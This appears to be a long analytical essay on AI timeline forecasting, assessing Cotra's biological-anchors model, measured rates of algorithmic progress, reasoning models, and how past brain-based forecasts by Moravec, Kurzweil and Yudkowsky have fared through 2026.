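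The argument also depends on developers not soon finding a way for networks to learn from as few examples as people do. They had already been trying for decades. Larger networks do learn from fewer examples, but on the trend Kokotajlo sketches, networks even a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more than people do. Developers could use computers to search for a better method, but evolution took so long to find one that a modest search would probably fail. Kokotajlo wrote these claims to be persuasive, hadn't checked them, and thought some looked false.

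AI's progress through 2026 has badly weakened the first half of the argument. Models that learned from vastly more text than any person could read have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Developers didn't need to match a child's efficiency to get this far. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems without a person supplying each solution. A trained model can also use a new document or a few examples in its instructions without further training, so it can need far less data to take on a new task than it needed in training.

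Two of Kokotajlo's four examples, chip design and AI theory, involve a lot of work of this kind, while running a company or leading an army involves much less. Thousands of copies of a model could pool what they learn on the job more completely than any group of people can. This would help with decisions that show results within days. It would help less with decisions whose results take three years, because adding copies doesn't shorten the wait.

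## Whether a new method can be counted as cheaper computation

Developers may find ways to build AI that work much better than today's methods. Cotra's forecast allows for these without predicting what they will be. It assumes that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, so a discovery has the same effect as a fall in the price of computing. This works only if the old methods could have achieved the same results with more computation.

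### An exchange rate between methods

Suppose a new method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP. To count it as cheaper computation, we need a number k such that

performance of the old method with k × C FLOP = performance of the new method with C FLOP.

In Cotra's forecast, the old methods are those of 2020. If the computation required halves every two and a half years, k is 2^4, or 16, for the methods of 2030, and a training run of 10^33 FLOP then counts as 1.6×10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. The forecast works only if k is finite at the level of performance that transformative AI requires, and grows at a predictable rate.

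In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra distinguishes steady improvements from breakthroughs that make it feasible to train a transformative model when this would otherwise have been practically impossible. Her halving time describes only the steady improvements.

Yudkowsky tests the assumption on past systems. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, and GPT-2 from 2019. At Cotra's rate, researchers using pre-2017 networks should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, first beat a professional Go player in 2015. Nine years at that rate would halve the compute needed three or four times, so the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky finds both conclusions implausible.

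Yudkowsky is probably right about Go. In the comments on his dialogue, Vanessa Kosoy asks whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic search method of chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. The method skips moves once it can show that they won't affect the result. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves. Even in the best case, alpha-beta pruning then needs about 16 times as much computation to look one move further ahead, so the extra compute in Yudkowsky's example would let it look only one move further. Some Go programs were starting to use a better kind of search in 2006, but they were still far from professional strength.

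### A range in which more compute helps

Mark Xu, another commenter, thinks old methods can stop improving without ruining the forecast. In his view, each method improves noticeably with more compute only within a certain range. Within the old method's range, the new one may be only slightly better. He suggests that AlphaGo's method might be worth no more than a tenfold increase in compute at small scale, though he says he has no idea whether this is true. He thinks new methods matter mainly because they keep improving with amounts of compute that the old ones couldn't use.

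If researchers replace each method at about the time it stops improving, performance keeps rising with compute as if a single method had continued. A forecaster can extend that combined curve past the point where the methods of 2020 stop improving. An amount of "2020 compute" is then a position on the curve, whether or not anybody could use that much compute well with the methods of 2020.

Kosoy objected that this assumes researchers would find each new method soon after they could afford to use it, and that the curve would keep its shape when they switched to a method that works quite differently. She saw no reason why the curve should do so. It is also unclear where on the curve transformative AI would be. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings based on the results of their games, but nobody has a similar rating for the work transformative AI would do.

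Cotra's network anchors don't use such a rating either. If 2020 methods stop improving too early, a brain-sized network trained with them won't work, and a later method might need a completely different amount of compute for a network of that size. Kosoy did accept that Xu's account could justify using biology as an upper limit, as long as evolution couldn't find any methods that human researchers can't.

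Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. If so, those methods don't stop improving before they reach transformative AI, and k is finite at that level. But Yudkowsky rejected much the same premise when he denied that Cotra's route would work, and someone who doubts it has no reason to accept the exchange rate.

### Old and new chess programs

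We can check the exchange rate directly in chess because old programs still run. Christiano commissioned a comparison of Fritz, the 1995 computer champion, and Stockfish 8, released in 2016. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions use a neural network, and he wanted to compare only the compute used during a game.

A team trying to win in 1995 would have gained a factor of about 50 from modern software and far more than 1,000 from modern hardware. A 50-fold software gain over 21 years means the computation needed halved every three and a half to four years, a little slower than Cotra assumed for AI.

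But old programs can hardly play at the level of 2015 however much compute they use. So k is about 50 at the 1995 level, but at the 2015 level it is enormous or doesn't exist. The 2015 comparison is closer to what Cotra's forecast needs, because transformative AI would be far more capable than anything built with the methods of 2020.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, noted that raising a fixed program's Elo rating by the same amount takes a much larger increase in compute each time. Shulman answered that new algorithms also work poorly on old hardware. He took this as evidence that much of the work on software adapts it to larger machines, which would make software progress more predictable. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats older programs even with the same resources, except on old computers without enough memory to load it. He agreed that software adapts to hardware, but argued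 that better software could still change the hardware requirement for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### Measuring the rate

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the measurement that Cotra mainly relied on. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012, on ImageNet. The computation needed to do this fell 44-fold over those seven years, halving about every 16 months.

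Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on improving an ImageNet score, but they could not measure the cost of training a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were reasonable arguments for a slower rate, but Astral Codex Ten points out that AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019, and that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

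Epoch AI's estimate for language models is much faster, at about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The results measured loss, or how badly each model predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. The researchers did not retrain the models to match one another. They fitted a formula which, in the version they preferred, is

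loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β.

Each effective amount is the real amount multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year. On this basis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

This formula assumes steady progress, so its good fit is only modest evidence that progress is steady. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which newer methods change how quickly loss falls as networks grow. These predicted the data nearly as well, so we can't tell from the records whether a new method is worth the same factor at every scale.

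Estimates of the rate also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, which compounds over ten years to a factor of between about a thousand and 60 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate the rate directly from individual models and also got widely varying results.

Progress in other kinds of software has been uneven too. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, many of which had stagnated while others had improved enormously. They also describe an experiment with programs that solve logic puzzles. New programs running on 1999 computers solved about as many puzzles as old programs running on 2019 computers, so in that case twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

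### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which discoveries produced the gains. They replaced the newer parts of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Ho's estimate implied a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, so most of the saving still seemed to be unexplained.

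Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, at different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. For an early version of the transformer, they estimate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and extrapolate to 352 times at 2023 levels.

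These figures roughly fit a simple rule in which the transformer's advantage is eightfold when the LSTM uses 10^16 FLOP and grows by a factor of 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

| LSTM's training compute, FLOP | Transformer's advantage | Transformer's compute for the same loss, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 8 times | 1.3×10^15 |
| 10^19 | 55 times | 1.8×10^17 |
| 10^22 | 380 times | 2.7×10^19 |

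The same discovery counts as three halvings for a small developer and more than eight for a large one. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If that continues, the measured advantage over LSTMs will rise by almost 50% a year, even without further discoveries.

To answer Yudkowsky's question, older networks would probably have needed at least tens of times as much compute to match GPT-2, rather than twice as much. He was right that Cotra's rate doesn't describe the change to the transformer. But if the extrapolation holds, an older network could have matched GPT-2 with a finite amount of extra compute, so we can still count the transformer as cheaper computation.

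The figure for 2023 is extrapolated a long way from experiments on networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in how quickly the LSTMs improve would greatly change it. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360 times, about a sixth or a seventh of Ho's figure. They think better data, other small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the rest.

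The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each word. These seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those the rate of progress is zero. The right baseline for Cotra's forecast is the methods of 2020, when researchers had already switched to transformers. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to later changes come to roughly tenfold by 2023. The largest came from a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of data, which reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. A tenfold gain in three years is still several times more than Cotra assumed.

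Cotra's model treats compute and better methods as separate trends and multiplies them. If many methods pay off only at large scale, the trends are linked, and progress in methods will slow when spending on compute reaches its ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this, in which

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute.

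Under this formula, a better algorithm doesn't help until a developer has enough compute to use it. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at small scale. This is close to Shulman's view of chess. If this is right, progress depends less on compute than the past record suggests.

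### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

Since 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from reasoning models, a change that these measurements leave out. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. If it writes 10,000 words instead of 100, it uses roughly a hundred times as much computation on the question. After pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, developers train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

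The gains have been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

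The pattern is similar among models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall.

There is a good case that reasoning models still belong to the old paradigm. They are large networks that first learn to predict text, and most are transformers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the newer methods mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten review concluded that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not occurred. It treats reasoning as an interesting change in the trend, but not an insight large enough to upset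 Cotra's approach.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though the models cost much more to run. At the ordinary rate of progress, threefold a year, a gain of that size would take about two years.

But a one-time gain of that kind would raise performance without changing the trend afterward. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025,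 each by a factor of about two. The blogger suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later.

A single exchange rate can also hide whether a method lets AI do new tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. His model of AI research therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all. More of one can make up for a lack of the other only up to a point. If reasoning lets models do tasks that no number of copies of earlier models could do, the estimate of ten times as much compute may hold on average but not for those tasks.

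So reasoning models are not a new paradigm, if that means a new general way of building AI. Most of what has happened since 2020 fits Cotra's expectation that developers would scale up and improve large trained networks. But the change in speed after 2024 shows that progress can be uneven even within one paradigm.

### The break in 2026

The clearest departure so far is in OpenAI's own records. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Cotra also wrote the brain-based forecast. After pretraining each model, and before any further training, OpenAI had tested how well it predicted a fixed sample of the company's code kept out of the training data. Loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026,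 or 7.1 times as fast.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 47%.

At a steady rate of progress, loss would normally fall more and more slowly, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss that training can still remove. If a single scaling law covers all 13 models, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen more than sevenfold.

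Better methods need not account for all of that, because effective compute also includes physical compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together. On this account, progress was steadier than it looks on the graph, but it wasn't visible in the models until 2026.

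As a rough check, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 on METR's trend from November 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. That averages just under 0.05 a year over the four years, about twice the earlier rate. So even if gw is right, someone who measured progress up to 2025 and assumed the same rate would continue would have underestimated the four-year average by about half.

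Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into pieces. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so it can't show this difference. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

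The rate of progress therefore depends heavily on what a forecaster measures. Judged by pretraining loss, OpenAI made almost no progress for three years and then improved rapidly. The capability indexes instead show the field speeding up in 2024 and staying on the new trend since. A constant rate may still be a fair approximation over several decades, when fast and slow periods can average out, but it is much less reliable over a few years. A burst of discoveries that cut the computation needed by a factor of a thousand would equal more than six years of progress at Epoch AI's threefold rate, or 20 to 30 years at Cotra's.

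## How the brain-based forecasts have fared

Most brain-based forecasts give one date for when a machine will have the brain's computing power and another, usually later, for when machines will match human intelligence. People on both sides of the debate have often judged the hardware date as if it were a prediction about AI. As of December 2026, most of the hardware dates have passed, and the AI dates are close enough to compare with what AI can do.

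### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's 1988 book gave 2010 as a date for a supercomputer, whereas Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec gives it for human-level AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue took the book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" to mean that intelligent machines would arrive by 2028. Kokotajlo checked the book and took the phrase to refer to personal computers, which fits its projection of a $1,000 machine by 2030. He thought Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by about 2038. Moravec imagined that a robot of that time would reason far better than a person but see and move only about as well.

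Moravec's later forecasts also have AI arriving well after the hardware. He expected cheap machines to have enough computing power in the 2020s, according to his 1998 paper. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about the same time, he expected robots with that much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that Moravec thought researchers needed the hardware before they could really begin, and did not commit to how long they would then take.

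Moravec's hardware dates held up well. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had passed ten trillion operations a second by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, about six years ahead of the book's date. A $700 graphics card could do the same by 2017. His later target of 10^14 operations a second was met roughly on time, since a $2,000 card from 2025 reaches it and $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025.

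Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, started from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2×10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

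| Forecast | Brain's computing power | Date for a $1,000 machine | Date for human-level AI | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | 2030 | About 2038 | More than ten years too late |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10^14 | 2020s | 2050 | About right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | About 2020 | 2029 | Much too early |

A $700 graphics card from 2020 performed about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, roughly 700 times less than Kurzweil expected. Lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If AI progress depended on hardware as closely as these forecasts assume, this shortfall should have delayed his AI date by almost twenty years, given a doubling of computing power every two years. Yet his date of 2029 now looks like a better guess than Moravec's 2038 or 2050, although Moravec's hardware forecast was much closer.

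This is partly because Moravec's estimate was for running a mind on a cheap machine, while developers have made most of their progress by training models in enormous data centres. At his figure of 10^14 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in 32 years. OpenAI used more than that to train GPT-3 in 2020, which fell well short of human-level AI.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also found Cotra's date itself suspicious because it fits a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict that strong AI is thirty years away. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, had a median of 2050. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge cited the same rule in a 1993 speech, in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

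In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says the rule fits past forecasts less well than this suggests. He looked at a collection of them and thought a trendline would put the date more than thirty years away for a forecast made in 2020. A commenter fitted the line and agreed, but found that a few very late predictions had a large effect on it. Without the predictions for dates after 2100, the rule fitted tolerably well, and the median forecast put the date 25 years away. Cotra's method also allowed answers other than thirty years. Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, while some people who used her report had medians of fifteen years or less.

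Moravec's forecasts are another poor fit. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about twenty years, with the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories. He later predicted that AI was about fifty years away.

Karnofsky takes more seriously a weaker version of the suspicion, that forecasters have been saying "a few decades" for a long time. He answers that this has been a good prediction for the last few decades. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, someone who said "forty years" in 1990 or "thirty years" in 2000 was about right. This is a fair reply to the claim that such forecasts must be wrong, but by the same reasoning, someone who chose thirty years for no reason would also have been about right.

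### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026. He thought most of it had held up, including its expectation that AI would improve mainly through more computation. The main error was in how fast effective compute would grow. He relied on figures from John Crox, who had compared the forecast of Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, with data from Epoch AI. According to those figures, real growth was

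3.6 (more computation) × 3.0 (better methods) ≈ 10.7 times a year.

Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year from computation and algorithmic progress together. Alexander says they expected algorithmic progress to contribute a factor of 1.3, which leaves about 2.8 for computation. On these numbers, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of the rest seems to come from longer training runs, which their models left out. Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 1.5 million.

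Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Two critics saw problems with her estimated rate of progress before it proved too low. Nostalgebraist briefly mentioned, while making a different complaint, how little evidence supported it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that progress would be faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges.

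Other critics thought her growth rates were too high. In a 2022 exchange recorded in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra assumed decades of rapid progress in hardware and algorithms. He said that hardware efficiency had recently been doubling about every 3.5 years, compared with the 2.5 years she assumed. Karnofsky replied that her report included a conservative version that used the slower doubling time and capped further gains in hardware efficiency at four orders of magnitude. That version still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. So it wasn't obvious at the time whether her growth rates were too high or too low.

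Davidson's model, published in 2023, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's rerun with Epoch AI's numbers moved it to 2030. Crox changed two inputs. Faster growth moved the date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the training compute required with 2022 methods from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. Crox based the lower figure on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research, and on Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it would take to reach 100%, so the brain plays no direct part in it.

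A critic on the forum LessWrong thought Alexander had been too kind. Cotra's evolution anchor mostly counts the computation of nematodes, which the critic considered irrelevant to how humans evolved. Averaging several estimates only helps if the process behind them is sound, and the critic thought this anchor showed that it wasn't. But the anchor had little effect on the forecast date. If Cotra had spread its 10% weight over everything else, her probability of transformative AI by 2050 would have risen from 47% to 52% at most. Perfect anchors would also not have corrected the errors in her growth rates.

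### Did Cotra choose a date that sounded reasonable?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten's review suggested another explanation, that social pressure may have more or less settled the date in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, perhaps she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer sounding reasonable. The reader meant this as the motivated reasoning that most people do, not as deceit.

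The evidence was that Cotra's later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI, become more optimistic about training on tasks with quick feedback, and been surprised by how fast AI had progressed. But she said that most of the change came from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. The reader acknowledged that she published this before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion more than anything else.

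After considering the idea, Alexander believed it less. The rate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error, and he thought only one study of it had been available to her. Even if she had rounded that study's figure up instead of down, her date would have been far too late. The reader answered that the 2022 update made about five changes that shortened the forecast, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so there had been other ways to get an earlier date.

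The reader is right about that. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. This shows that the model left a lot to the user's judgement, and that two informed people could use it to get dates twenty years apart. It doesn't show that social pressure influenced Cotra's choices, and it would be very hard to find out whether it did.

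### Later forecasts

Cotra's more recent forecasts have also proved too cautious. In March, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January predictions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR, where she now works, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. She had guessed that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier.

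That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She kept her probability that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at 10%, and wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend ruling it out.

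In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though the figure could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

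Other forecasters reacted similarly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also reports a strong shift to earlier dates. In his February review, Alexander thought AI's contribution to its own development had barely begun to have effects and so could not explain why Cotra's forecast was too late, but by November it had become one of the main reasons to expect AI even sooner.

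### Present compute and present abilities

Alexander puts the training compute of GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute then grew 10.7 times a year for six years, the largest training runs of 2026 would be worth

10^23 FLOP × 10.7^6 ≈ 1.5×10^29 FLOP

with the methods of 2020. That is 15 times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor (10^28) and about 700 times less than the median of her short-horizon anchor (10^32). On her original trends, developers would have reached this level only in the early 2030s, when her model gave about a 10% chance that they could afford to train transformative AI.

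The physical part of this estimate agrees with what we know about actual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A more exact figure for GPT-3 is 3×10^23 FLOP, and growth of 3.6 times a year from there gives about 1.3×10^26 FLOP by Grok-3's release. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

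The contribution of better methods is much less certain. The calculation assumes a threefold gain every year, or about 700-fold over six years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, so the total could be between about 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The figure of 10.7 also comes from the years up to 2025, so it leaves out the changes of 2026. If the methods of 2020 could not match today's models at any scale, the total is meaningless.

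Growth in effective compute may also slow soon. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend on the largest training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expected developers to reach that limit around 2027. Effective compute would then grow about 7.6-fold a year, unless developers used more chips to make up for the limit on training time.

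AI in late 2026 can do a great deal, but its abilities are uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on research tasks it gave its agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents finished 46% of them without help in October, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code for serving models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best model scored 174 in November, while o3 scored 149.

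This AI is not yet transformative, because it has not sped up economic growth anywhere near tenfold. But it now helps develop its successors, which could soon make AI transformative. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the level needed for a superhuman AI researcher would be around 5×10^30 FLOP by the end of that year, or somewhat more if progress keeps accelerating. That would be much closer to Cotra's short-horizon anchor than to her medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily.

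Alexander, by contrast, rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not transformative. But this is evidence about the length of tasks a finished model can do, which is what METR's time horizon measures. Cotra's horizon length is how long feedback takes during training. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, and models that first learn to do this can now do work that would take a person a day. This suggests that short-horizon training can go further than Cotra expected in 2020, though developers have also added reinforcement learning on longer problems.

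### Yudkowsky's predictions

Nobody has directly tested Yudkowsky's guess that a brain-sized GPT would level off at about the capability he expected of GPT-4. Cotra's hypothetical brain-sized network has about 3×10^14 parameters, and no developer is known to have trained one that large with 2020 methods.

If his guess meant that large networks of this general kind would stop improving at about GPT-4's level, it was wrong. It seemed partly right for a while, until progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. Models that still start by learning to predict text have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is far beyond anything GPT-4 could do.

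Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected looks much better. He never gave an official date, but a commenter tried to infer one in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion Yudkowsky started. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a joke he posted in December 2022 suggested about 2028. The commenter compared this with Cotra's forecast, which seemed to imply AI that dangerous by about 2056. The commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's prediction would be the better one if AI that powerful arrived before 2037, which seemed about 55% likely.

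Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that nobody knew the date and that, if he had to name a direction, Cotra's was too late. He deserves credit for the direction, but that prediction was much less demanding than Cotra's. His reasoning has fared less well, because he thought researchers would probably discover a new paradigm before the existing one succeeded, and so far the existing one has succeeded first. Alexander counts this as a success for Yudkowsky's overall argument, because either route would have brought AI sooner.

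Karnofsky has moved towards Yudkowsky's view of when transformative AI will arrive. In the same discussion, he puts its probability above 50% by about 2031, whereas in 2021 he put it at "at least 10%" by 2036. He adds that very few people had made more accurate specific predictions, though he thinks Kokotajlo was closer to the truth in one exchange. Another participant defended Cotra's approach as the worst way to forecast AI "except all those other approaches that have been tried."

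### Does the record test the biology?

Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because of the growth rates she assumed, none of which came from biology. To see how much they matter, we can keep her anchors unchanged and start from 10^23 FLOP in 2020. On her longer-run trends, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, because she expected spending to rise more slowly after 2025.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
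|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^32 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3×10^34 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^37 | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2066 | 2038 |

The later dates in both columns are too early because the calculation leaves out limits on spending and algorithmic progress. Even so, with the medium-horizon anchor, the faster growth rate alone moves the date from about 2049 to 2031. Davidson's model started from a higher requirement, so the same correction moved its date less.

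At the faster rate, the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 years apart, although they differ by 13 orders of magnitude. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the medium-horizon anchor will fit best. But an error of one order of magnitude in the growth of effective compute since 2020 would move each date by about a year, and the estimates of algorithmic progress could be off by more. We would therefore learn little from a roughly correct date about which anchor was right, or whether the brain was a good starting point.

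Newer forecasts mostly avoid the question. The AI Futures Project, to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, uses METR's time-horizon measurements to set the effective compute its model requires. Forecasters could not have done this in 1988 and would have found it difficult in 2020, when AI could do very little useful work on its own. The brain was a more useful reference point when there were no better ones.

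A more direct test would compare the models' size, which is based on the brain in the network anchors, with Cotra's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Developers of the leading models don't publish their sizes, so suppose a very large model uses a trillion parameters for each token, about 45 times as many as the largest Qwen3 model. At two FLOP per parameter and about five tokens per subjective second, it would perform about 10^13 FLOP per subjective second. That is a thousandth of Cotra's estimate and at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain.

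If models of about that size turn out to be transformative, Cotra's estimate of model size was too high, even if a corrected version of her forecast gets the date right. The comparison is not quite fair to her, because a smaller model can compensate by reasoning at length before it answers, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. Anyone testing her estimate would have to decide how much of that computation to count as part of the mind.
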